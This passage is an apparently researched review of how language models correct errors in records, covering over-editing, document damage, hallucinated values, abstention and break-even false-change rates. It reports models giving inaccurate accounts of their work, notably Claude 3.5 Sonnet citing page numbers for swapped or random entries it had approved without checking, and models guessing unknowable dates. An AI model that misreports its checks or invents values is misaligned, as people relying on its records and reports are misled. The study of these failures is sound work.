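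Kai and colleagues give a related example in which a misspelling hid a wrong diagnosis. The text misspelled "urethritis", but the symptoms described pointed to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling, which made the sentence read well, but left the wrong diagnosis in place.

The evidence that models change correct entries because they are biased toward more common terms is still indirect. A model may instead have trouble with rare terms because it hasn't learned them. Researchers could separate these explanations by taking pairs of correct entries that a model has been shown to interpret correctly, one common and one rare, and comparing how often it changes each, but none of these studies did so.

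### How much should a correction change?

Some text is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. For example, Chinese punctuation rules forbid a comma between two book titles in a list, but Kai and colleagues note that native speakers often overlook such errors unless they check the rules. Models were less reliable at finding grammar and punctuation errors than at finding wrong words. Kai and colleagues think that models both miss errors and make unnecessary changes in this grey area because they lack a stable standard for deciding what to change.

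Fixed rules alone don't solve the problem. The best of the three commercial products relies partly on rules to find punctuation and grammar errors, but only 23% of its corrections on the CLFEC paragraphs were right. The other two did about as badly.

Models also make kinds of corrections that people didn't ask for. Mixtral often corrected grammar when Sarwar and colleagues asked it to fix spelling in the aged-care notes. Asking it to fix only grammar also led to spelling changes, and the researchers eventually gave up trying to separate the two.

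Editing did reduce the share of words that were misspelt or run together, from 7.5% to 3.4%. But this measure ignores grammar, so we can't tell from it whether the unrequested changes were right. It is also unclear how well Mixtral identified the misspelt words. The article reports that it did so correctly in 45% of 136 notes in the results section, but 63% in the abstract. The higher figure may include the 17% of notes in which Mixtral made a single mistake.

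Changes that a model wasn't asked to make can be improvements. While preparing their training data, Staruch and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to fix only the spacing in sentences that people had already corrected. It made other changes to between 6% and 8% of the sentences. Annotators reviewed a sample of these and found that 72% to 81% of the changes were needed to fix errors that the human correctors had missed. Another 10% to 13% were wrong, which is at most about one in 100 of all the sentences. Most of the rest were optional.

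That trade-off would be good for a learner's essay but is less clearly good for a medical record, because staff who ask for a spacing fix have no reason to check whether the words have changed. The result also shows that some apparent over-corrections are real repairs. Scoring the model against the human-corrected sentences would have counted those repairs as mistakes.

### Correcting in two passes

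Dividing the work into stages is one way to try to control it. Kai and colleagues tested a version in which the model first corrected the language, then searched the web to check the facts in the resulting text. They compared this with a single pass, in which the model searched first and then corrected language and facts together. They also tested an agent, a model that plans its own work and uses tools over several rounds. The table gives the edit rates on error-free paragraphs, where the right number is again 0.

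| Edits per 100 characters | Plain prompt | One pass with search | Two passes with search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Two editing passes gave lower precision than one for all four models, with the largest drop for Kimi-K2.5, from 0.65 to 0.47. Kai and colleagues suggest that each pass is another opportunity to make unnecessary edits, and that a larger share of the second pass's edits will be unnecessary because it starts from cleaner text. They also suggest that the first pass may reword a sentence so that the second can no longer match its factual correction to the text.

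The first explanation fits Kimi-K2.5, which made more than twice as many edits to error-free text with two passes as with one. It does not fit DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B, which made almost the same number either way. These two models made many more such edits when they had web search. Kai and colleagues do not explain why, but it may be because search results often give a different date or figure for the same thing, which makes a correct entry look wrong.

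In one reported case, an agent nearly changed a correct entry. A paragraph gave the number of items on an official list as 136, but one search result gave 123. The agent searched again, found that 123 was out of date and left the paragraph alone. A model that could search only once would have had to choose between the two figures without this check.

### Damage from rewriting whole documents

The CLFEC models proposed changes to particular passages, so the rest of the text was safe. A model that returns a whole file can change any part of it. Laban and colleagues used the DELEGATE-52 benchmark to test this kind of editing on the accounting ledger and other documents, and found that a lot can go wrong.

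The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting and genealogy to crystallography and music notation. For each field, Laban and colleagues collected real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In each round trip, the model follows an instruction to change the document, then follows the opposite instruction in a separate session to restore it. The score is the similarity between the original document and the restored one. The full test chains ten round trips, each starting from the document the last one produced. Throughout the test, the model also receives related files that it doesn't need.

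This design can test long jobs without a correct answer for every step, but it needs a good measure of similarity. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to measure it. The one for recipes bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

The 19 models had an average loss of 50% after 20 instructions, about twice that of the three best. Results varied greatly between fields. Seventeen models could edit Python code with almost no loss, but the best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, ending with a score of 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

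Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores were six percentage points lower on average than without the tools. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. In principle, such tools should prevent some of this damage, because a model can use them to change one line and leave the rest of a file untouched.

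The models often didn't make targeted edits, so this does not show that targeted editing fails. GPT 4.1 used code alone for only 10% of its edits and usually wrote out the new file itself. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45%. Working with tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to read, and long inputs tend to make models less reliable. Laban and colleagues say a more sophisticated system might do better.

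The benchmark has several limits as evidence about correction:

- It includes only edits that another instruction can reverse, and a round trip can't show which of the two steps caused the damage.
- A model can score well by doing only part of a task, since a smaller change is easier to undo. Another model judged that this happened in about one in six steps, so the scores may be slightly too high.
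- Models find reorganising a whole document harder than making local changes. Most corrections are local, so they would probably do less damage.
- Nobody reviews the document between steps, as a person might in practice.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from copying. Larger documents lost more, perhaps because each copied entry carries some risk of error, but they are also harder to split, sort and merge. The scores do not separate mistakes in those tasks from accidental changes to entries that should have stayed the same.

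### What reduces unnecessary changes?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may leave everything as it is. In their prompts for correcting text, Kai and colleagues told the models to change only clear errors, leave doubtful passages alone, not improve the style, and return an empty list if a text contained no errors. The models still made the unnecessary edits described above, so these instructions were not enough. We can't tell how much the instructions helped without a comparison with prompts that lacked them.

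Training has a stronger effect, but it also makes the model miss more errors. Staruch and colleagues varied the mix of training examples. They also trained Gemma 2 in two stages, first on sentences with errors and then only on correct ones. They controlled the second stage through the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes in response to each example.

| Learning rate in the second stage | Precision | Recall |
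|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.0000003 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A developer can therefore choose how cautious the model should be, and for high-stakes records might accept the lower recall. However, going from the middle row to the last one halves recall and raises precision by only six points. Staruch and colleagues warn that developers would have to tune the setting again for each new model or dataset. They worked only with English learners' writing, so a hospital would need its own examples of unusual but correct entries.

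Park and colleagues kept more of the recall by letting GPT-3.5 over-correct and then having a much smaller model, T5, repair the result. T5 received both the original sentence and the over-corrected one. For half of its training, the target was the fully corrected sentence, and for the other half it was a version that kept only GPT-3.5's correct changes and restored the original wording everywhere else. On a standard test of learners' essays, this second step raised precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and lowered recall only from 0.69 to 0.68.

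This seems to contradict the CLFEC result that a second pass makes things worse. The results probably differ because CLFEC's second pass looked for further errors, whereas T5 had also learned to undo bad changes. Simply asking a large model to do the same job did not work. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo the over-corrected sentences, along with a cautious correction for comparison, precision fell further. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

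Another approach ties every edit to one exact passage. In the agent version of CLFEC, the model submits both the original passage and its replacement. An ordinary program then checks that the original passage occurs exactly once in the source. If the passage is missing, appears more than once or would stay the same, the program rejects the edit and returns the reason, so the model can try again.

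Suppose a model is correcting the levothyroxine dose in the invented patient record. If it submits "500" as the text to replace and that number also appears elsewhere, the program will reject the edit as ambiguous. If it submits "500 micrograms", the edit goes through and the rest of the record stays the same. This prevents the accidental damage that comes from rewriting a document, but it doesn't stop the model from deliberately making unnecessary edits. For example, changing the patient's age from 103 to 83 would pass the same check, because "103" appears in the record.

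With three of the four models, the agent made fewer edits to error-free text than the plain prompt did, and GLM-4.7 had the lowest rate, 0.15. With Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.87. Kai and colleagues credit the improvement to planning, because the agent has to list its checks before it changes anything, which they think filters out matters of taste. They did not test planning separately from the rest of the system. They also report that the agent cut DeepSeek-V3.2's edits to error-free text by 64% compared with the single pass with search, but the reduction was only 15% compared with the plain prompt.

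### False claims that models leave alone

Models can also fail in the opposite way and leave a false claim uncorrected, even though they correct it in other contexts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. When a claim stood alone, the models corrected it 80% to 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues then put the same claims into routine writing tasks. Of the claims each model had corrected before, Qwen3.5-Plus left 19% uncorrected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 31% and GPT-5.1 left 90%.

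These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that didn't mention an error was partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and some models let a claim pass only after several attempts. Even so, an office that uses a model to summarise or reformat records can't assume that it will mention the errors it could recognise. A general reminder to check the facts may not be enough. On 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had let pass, adding such an instruction raised its correction rate from 0 to only about 20%. Llama 3.1 8B corrected just under 40% of these claims with or without the instruction.

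## Why do models supply values they cannot know?

Whether a model can repair an error depends on where the correct value is. It may be elsewhere in the record, in another source, or nowhere. A model will usually return a value in all three cases, and its wording doesn't show which case applies.

Suppose the invented patient's record misspells her drug as "levothyroxne". Only one drug has a name close to that, and it treats the underactive thyroid that the record also mentions. The record therefore contains enough information to correct the spelling.

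Now suppose she was born on 14 January 1923 and a clerk typed 17 January. Both dates fit her age of 103, so only a birth certificate or similar document can reveal the error. Laws raise the same problem. The fine of 500,000 yuan that became 300,000 in the CLFEC paragraph comes from a law that China amended in October 2025. Both sums are plausible, and a model can correct the wrong one only if it has seen the amended text, in training or through a search.

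The blank date of her last blood test can be even harder to fill in correctly. If the laboratory has lost its copy of the result and the notes show only that she had the test on a weekday from March through May 2026, there are 65 possible dates. Even if the clinic took blood only on Mondays, 13 would remain, and the best guess would be wrong 12 times in 13. Because the information no longer exists, even a better model could only pick a likely date or leave the field blank.

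### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the share of a model's statements that will be wrong:

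error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the error rate the model would have if it sorted an even mixture of true and false statements by the probability it gives each one. V/E is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in its training text.

For birthdays the model has never seen, it can tell true dates from false ones no better than chance, so m is about 1/2. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 1/364. After the first stage of training δ tends to be small, which puts the limit close to 1, meaning that nearly every such birthday the model states will be wrong. The limit would not constrain a model that always answered "I don't know", because its δ would be very large.

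Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On the lost test date, a guess would earn 1/65 of a point on average, and a blank would earn none. If a wrong date lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Scoring a corrector purely by the errors it repairs creates the same incentive, because leaving a blank unfilled counts as a miss.

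### Correcting facts with and without a search

One group of CLFEC paragraphs has only a factual error, such as a wrong name, an outdated rule or a wrong figure. Kai and colleagues gave these paragraphs to four large models, with and without web search. With search, the model read the paragraph and wrote up to three queries. A program kept the three most relevant excerpts, cut each to 512 characters and added its title, link and date. The model then corrected the paragraph with the excerpts in its prompt.

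| Factual errors | Precision without search | Recall without search | Precision with search | Recall with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 24% | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18% | 31% | 56% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 13% | 18% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 44% | 34% | 72% |
| Average | 24% | 31% | 40% | 72% |

Search raised the average F1 from 26.9% to 49.7%. The true gain is probably larger, because DeepSeek's scores without search look like a copying mistake. They are identical to its scores on the paragraphs with both language and factual errors, and its recall on factual errors is only 19% in a separate breakdown by error type. If DeepSeek is excluded, search raises the average F1 from 21% to 51%.

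Even with search, six in ten changes were wrong. Some of these must have been needless rewordings rather than invented facts, and the scoring also counts a valid repair as wrong if it differs from the single reference answer. Still, a corrector with this precision could not safely overwrite anything.

Retrieval also depends on the source being current. An official copy of the cybersecurity law from before the amendment would still be the wrong text to use. A date on each excerpt helps only if the model takes it into account. A model may also fail to follow a good source. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that search reduced invented medical content but did not eliminate it, and that retrieval could help less when a model had trouble reconciling the retrieved text with what it had learned in training. The study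 tested models from early 2025 and before.

### When a spelling fix hides a wrong fact

In the CLFEC text, models corrected the misspelt "urethritis" but left the wrong diagnosis in place. The typing error had hidden the factual one, which Kai and colleagues call a masking effect. The correction can leave the record worse than before, because the misspelling might have led a reader to recheck the diagnosis.

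Masking may partly explain why all four models, when they had search, repaired the smallest share of errors in paragraphs with both factual and language errors. GLM-4.7 repaired 78% of the errors in paragraphs with only a factual error, 72% in those with only language errors and 66% in those with both. But Kai and colleagues did not count how many of the missed errors were hidden by a typing error, so the size of the effect is unknown.

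People can make the same mistake when they write reference answers. ECSpell, an older dataset for Chinese spelling correction, includes a sentence that calls the US Constitution a flexible "line law". The reference answer corrects "line law" to "constitution" but keeps "flexible", although the US Constitution is rigid. A model trained on such answers would learn to fix the spelling and leave the false claim unchanged.

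### Page numbers for false entries

A model given the right source may still not check an entry against it. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, tested this on a table of data that a researcher had extracted from ten documents about health and town planning. They planted errors in the table, gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the documents, and told the model to compare the two carefully.

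| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Random sentence in place of an excerpt | 1 of 4 |
| Entries swapped between columns or documents | none (40 cells affected) |

The model reportedly caught 2 of 39 errors. Its output described the swapped entries as correct and gave page numbers for them. It also cited pages as the source of two of the random sentences, which did not come from those pages. A reader would reasonably assume from the page numbers that the model had checked those pages.

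The model had also reviewed the table before anyone planted errors in it. It proposed 53 changes, and the researcher who made the table thought 12 of them might add value. When the model later reviewed the version with planted errors, it approved nearly all of those errors.

This was a small test of a model from 2024, which had to check whole tables against five documents at a time. A newer model checking one entry at a time might do much better. But the documents contained the information needed to identify the ten wrong dates, and the model still approved nine of them.

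### Requiring a quotation

A stricter rule is to make the model copy the exact passage that supports its value. An ordinary program can then check that the passage occurs in the source, which exposes any invented quotation. The person approving the change can compare the value with the passage without opening another document.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with recent models. Fourteen models used sections of four medical guidelines to answer 222 invented clinical questions, and had to attach an exact quotation to each claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines. Another language model judged whether each quotation supported every point of its claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 70.

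| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% |

Most models easily copied text accurately but had more trouble quoting enough of it to support the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be advised about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The text it quoted supported the aspirin, the dose and the reason for taking it, but did not mention 12 weeks.

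The judging model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found full support for 85% of these extra claims. But a reader still can't tell a detail that the model left unsupported from one that it made up. The test was also easy, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

For a single value such as a date, a program could also require the new value to appear in the quoted passage. This would stop the invented 12 February unless the source mentioned that date for another reason. It would not help with an outdated source, because the quotation would be exact but the value would still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also warn about outdated guidelines.

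A second model can check whether a source supports a value, but it tends to miss unsupported values that are true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to list everything in a summary that its source did not support. The models most often missed true details that were absent from the source, such as the name of an asteroid that the source left unnamed. When people replaced these details with similar but false ones, the models caught 88% of the false ones. The models had apparently been checking the details against their own knowledge as well as the source.

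In a medical record, such a checker might therefore approve the usual dose of a drug even if the notes gave no dose. It should make this mistake less often with the date of a patient's test, because general knowledge doesn't include that date. *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks statements against a patient's health record, has a separate label, "Not Addressed", for anything the record does not mention. The label covers both invented statements and new information a clinician wants to add, so a person still has to tell them apart.

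### Asking the model more than once

Another way to catch a guess is to ask the same question several times and accept the value only if the answers agree. This would have worked for Kalai's birthday, where the model gave three different dates. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but repeated errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of detection method tested in the paper performed poorly on repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model improved detection, because different models often repeat different errors.

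When a value is missing, a model's most likely guess may be the same each time. If most patients have a blood test on the day of their appointment, a model could fill in a missing test date with the appointment date on every attempt.

*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) tested a combination of these defences on invented clinical notes. The model had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, or decline to answer. If it answered, a program checked that the quotation it gave appeared in the note, then repeated the question up to three times and withheld the answer if fewer than half of the replies agreed.

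Andrew then had a language model rewrite the notes to remove the timing without leaving a gap. In 238 notes, neither a search for time words nor the same model acting as a judge could recover the order of events. The system answered 28% of these anyway, compared with 76% before the rewriting. In another 269 notes, a hint of the order remained, and the system answered 69%. Only 38% of those answers were right, barely more than the 35% it would get across the whole collection by always choosing the most common answer.

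The drop from 76% to 28% shows that the system responded to missing evidence, since a light rewrite that kept the timing made almost no difference. But the 28% may be too favourable, because the tested model had helped select those notes.

Other notes stayed intact except for an added sentence saying that the timing had been omitted. The system had answered 59% of these notes before the sentence was added, and answered none afterwards. An older kind of language model, trained with such statements, did even worse without them. It answered all 81 of the notes whose timing had been removed without a statement, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 59%. A test that states what is missing will make a system look much safer than it is, because real records seldom state what they leave out.

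### Using the model's confidence

A model can also attach a confidence score to each value, so that a program can accept the values with high scores and send the rest to a person. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the values are right, so that, for example, about 90% of the values scored at 90% are right. A score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from a number it includes in its output, or from how often repeated answers agree.

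*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found all three unreliable for extracting fields from documents. At thresholds an office might use, all three accepted nearly everything. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, built a system that reads each document in two different ways. One reading tends to invent values for fields that are unclear or absent, and the other tends to miss fields that do not stand out on the page. On a set of invoices where 26% of the extractions were wrong, 99.1% of the values in the system's highest confidence band were right. The system's practical value depends on how many fields reach that band, since people must handle the rest.

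Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold. People check a sample of the model's values, and a program then sets the threshold so that errors among accepted values should stay below a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) applies the method to medical texts, on the grounds that word probabilities do not reliably show whether a fact is right.

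The guarantee holds only if the new records and the checked sample are alike, as if both were drawn at random from the same set. It can fail when a form changes or when records come from a different hospital. It also covers only the average error rate, so a system could keep its overall error rate below 1% even if most of its errors were invented dates.

### Leaving the value blank

Each of these checks ends in a choice between giving a value and abstaining. Models still abstain far too rarely when the choice is left to them. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from clinical questions, and human reviewers judged that abstaining was right in 78% of the resulting cases. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

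*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry abstraction* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with real hospital records. Two Claude models answered questions for a US heart registry from the files of 25 patients, with instructions to answer when confident and decline when not. Across 4,214 responses, they declined 1% and got 9% wrong.

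The models did worst on the timing of events, with an accuracy of 62%. Their accuracy was 20% on the date and time of arrival at the hospital, yet they declined only 5% of the timing questions. These values could be known, since two trained people who answered the same questions agreed on about 98% of them overall. But a file may give different times in a triage note, an ambulance handover and a bill, and the reader has to work out which is right. Carta Healthcare, which ran the study and employs two of its authors, had no obvious reason to make the models look bad. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only four timing questions and 25 patients.

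Even the most accurate model may supply values it cannot know. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared models with doctors at marking answers to medical questions. The doctors abstained more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose marks were closest to the doctors' never abstained, so nothing flagged their wrong marks for a doctor to review.

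A model that abstains can also seek help, which is more useful than leaving a blank. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) lets models decide on a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. For a missing test date, a model would ask the laboratory in case the date was recorded there. If the laboratory had nothing, the model would treat the date as lost and pass the record to a nurse.

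Qwen, Gemini and GPT models disagreed about what to do in 137 of 200 cases, even though they had the same evidence. Extra information had a clearer effect on whether Qwen made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right. A model that asks for more information may therefore become more willing to commit to an answer without becoming much more accurate.

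## How rare must false changes be for automatic correction to help?

Most records contain far more clean entries than faulty ones, so a model that seldom alters a clean entry can still create more errors than it repairs. Suppose 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 entries are faulty, a prevalence of 1%, and a model overwrites every entry it flags as faulty. It flags 90% of the faulty entries and correctly repairs 90% of those, but it also alters 1% of the clean entries.

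| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Right repair | 810 |
| Wrong repair | 90 |
| Missed error | 100 |
| Changed clean entry | 990 |
| Clean entry left alone | 98,010 |

The archive now has 90 + 100 + 990 = 1,180 errors, up from 1,000. More than four in five of the 1,180 are entries that were correct before the model changed them.

### Precision when errors are rare

Let p be the prevalence, r the model's recall for detection and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean entries that it flags. Of all entries, a share pr is faulty and flagged, and a share (1 − p)f is clean and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

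precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In the archive this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%. The table shows how this percentage changes as errors become rarer, if the model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Faulty entries in 100,000 | Precision of the flags | Errors after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 1,180 |
| 100 | 8% | 1,018 |

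Test collections tend to resemble the first row. About half of MEDEC's notes contain an error, and *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses 828 synthetic reports with errors and 828 without. Such collections can be used to estimate r and f, but the precision measured on them applies only to archives with the same proportion of faulty records.

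*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models, several of them current, and calculated what share of each model's error flags would be correct if errors were rarer. The models checked calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the machine setting that delivers a prescribed dose of radiation. In one version of the test, they saw only a colleague's final result, which was wrong half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 149 of 150 wrong results and 6 of 150 right ones, so 96% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of the results had been wrong, 20% of its flags would have been correct. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which flagged 16 right results, the share would have dropped from 90% to 9%.

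GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 clean results, which would make its precision 100% at any prevalence. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 2.4% could also raise none in a test of that size. Allowing for that, Nusrat can conclude only that at least 28% of the model's flags would be right at a prevalence of 1%. When errors are this rare, 150 clean results are too few to distinguish an excellent checker from a poor one.

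The formula also assumes that a model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same outside the benchmark, and they may not. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on finding left-right errors in X-ray reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. In a balanced set, where a radiologist had created the errors by swapping "left" and "right", 98% of the model's flags were correct, compared with only 22% in real reports from one of the group's branches.

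About 1.2% of the real reports contained such an error. At that prevalence, GPT-4o's rates on the balanced set would give a precision of about 36%, so the rarity of errors explains most of the fall, but probably not all of it. Many of the real reports covered several examinations at once, and GPT-4o's flags were less reliable on those. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models checked clinical notes for omissions, and both detection and false alarms rose steeply when the test moved from planted omissions to real notes.

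### The break-even rate

Overwriting reduces the number of errors only if the model repairs more entries than it spoils. Let q be the share of faulty entries that it repairs rightly, which in the archive is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The model then removes errors from a share pq of all entries and adds errors to a share (1 − p)f, where f is now the false-change rate. Wrong repairs make no difference to the count, because those entries were faulty before and still are. The gains and losses are equal when

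f = pq / (1 − p)

For the archive, this gives a limit of 0.0081 / 0.99, or about 0.82%. At that rate the model would alter 810 clean entries, as many as it repairs. Repairing every error would raise the limit only to about 1%, so as a rule of thumb the false-change rate must be lower than the prevalence of errors.

The same equation gives the lowest prevalence of faulty entries at which a given model helps, f / (f + q). The model in the example helps only if at least 1.2% of the archive's entries are faulty.

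Real models can be far from break-even. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw only the results in MedPhysBench, it gave the right replacement for 83% of the wrong ones, slightly better than the model in the example. But it also gave a wrong replacement in all 16 of its false alarms. If it checked 100,000 results, of which 1,000 were wrong, and overwrote those it flagged, it would leave about 10,700 errors at the same rates.

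It is less clear whether automatic correction would help with the Wenzhou radiology reports. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 caught 83% of errors, that 95% of its corrections were acceptable, and that it flagged 3% of clean reports. At those rates, if it had been allowed to overwrite the reports, it would have broken even when about 3.7% of them contained errors. But the false-alarm rate is so uncertain that the break-even point could be anywhere between about 1% and 10%. Estimating a false-change rate precisely enough to settle the question takes far more than 100 clean reports.

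### Weighting errors by harm

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that an error the model creates does h times as much harm as an error that was there before, and that its wrong repairs are as harmful as its changes to clean entries. Wrong repairs now matter, because they replace one level of harm with another. If w is the share of faulty entries that the model repairs wrongly (0.09 in the archive), the break-even rate becomes

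f = p(q + w(1 − h)) / ((1 − p)h)

When h = 1, this is the earlier formula. The table gives the total harm in the archive after correction. Each original error counts as 1, so the total before correction is 1,000.

| Harm of a new error, compared with an old one | Break-even false-change rate | Total harm after correction |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4.5% | 316 |
| The same | 0.82% | 1,180 |
| Twice | 0.36% | 2,260 |
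| Five times | 0.09% | 5,500 |

At ten times the harm, the break-even rate is zero, because the 90 wrong repairs alone would cancel the benefit of the 810 right ones, even if the model never changed a correct entry.

Whether h is above or below 1 depends on which errors the model removes and which it adds. If the old errors include tenfold dosing errors and the model mostly makes needless wording changes, h is small and even a fairly careless model may do good. But a model's wrong values tend to look plausible, so it would be safer to assume that h is greater than 1 for doses and dates.

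The kinds of error in an archive matter too. In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) report spelling mistakes in 4.13% of 571,264 radiology reports from a hospital in Wuhan, but confusions of left and right in only 0.06%. A corrector could greatly reduce the total number of errors by fixing spelling and still leave more reports with the wrong side than it found. To avoid that, with the same repair rate as in the archive, it would have to introduce a wrong side into fewer than about 1 in 2,000 of the reports that had the side right. A department should therefore work out the break-even rate separately for each kind of error that could hurt someone.

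### GPT-4 on 10,000 real reports

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the best-known field test in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. They first tested GPT-4 on head CT reports, half of them with inserted errors, and it found 84% of the interpretation errors and 89% of the factual errors. They then ran it on 10,000 unaltered reports that doctors had judged error-free.

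GPT-4 found 96 real errors in these reports, so the true prevalence was at least 1%, about the same as in the invented archive. But only 5% of its flags were correct according to the article, while a later paper by the same group puts the figure at 6%, or roughly 15 false alerts for each real error. If each flag concerned a different report, GPT-4 raised false alarms on between 15% and 18% of the reports without errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues judged 14% of the false positives potentially beneficial. According to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*, false alarms were more common in reports with more conclusions, because GPT-4 had trouble identifying the most important findings.

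### The multipass framework

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to cut the false alarms by dividing the work into three passes:

1. A small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-nano) strips away headers, technical notes and other material, leaving the findings and the conclusions.
2. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, lists possible errors in what remains.
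3. In a separate prompt, o3 checks each candidate against the whole report and drops those that would be acceptable in ordinary practice.

In one report, for instance, the radiologist wrote that the liver had a normal shape and then described numerous lesions in it. A liver of normal shape can contain lesions, but o3 treated the two statements as a contradiction when it ran without the third pass. Adding the third pass corrected this error.

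The test used 1,000 X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports, which doctors had again marked as error-free. Two physicians reviewed every flag, and two radiologists settled the final labels.

| | Real errors flagged | False flags | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| All three passes | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

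The full framework more than doubled precision and cost less to run, because o3 had less text to read and made its final check only on reports with a candidate error. It also found every error that the simpler versions found. With so few errors, the true precision could be anywhere from 9% to 25%. Nobody searched the unflagged reports, so the number of errors that all three versions missed is unknown.

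The choice of model mattered about as much as the extra passes. Replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini lowered the full framework's precision to 8.1%.

At 16% precision, the framework is still far from fit to overwrite reports. If it had applied all its suggestions, it would have corrected at most 14 reports and changed 74 others without good reason. The harm might have been smaller than that, because 16 of 30 sampled false flags only replaced one acceptable wording with another. Kim, Lee and colleagues also counted typing errors and anything they could not confirm from the scan as false alarms, so the real precision was probably somewhat higher.

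### A precision of 90% in Kunming

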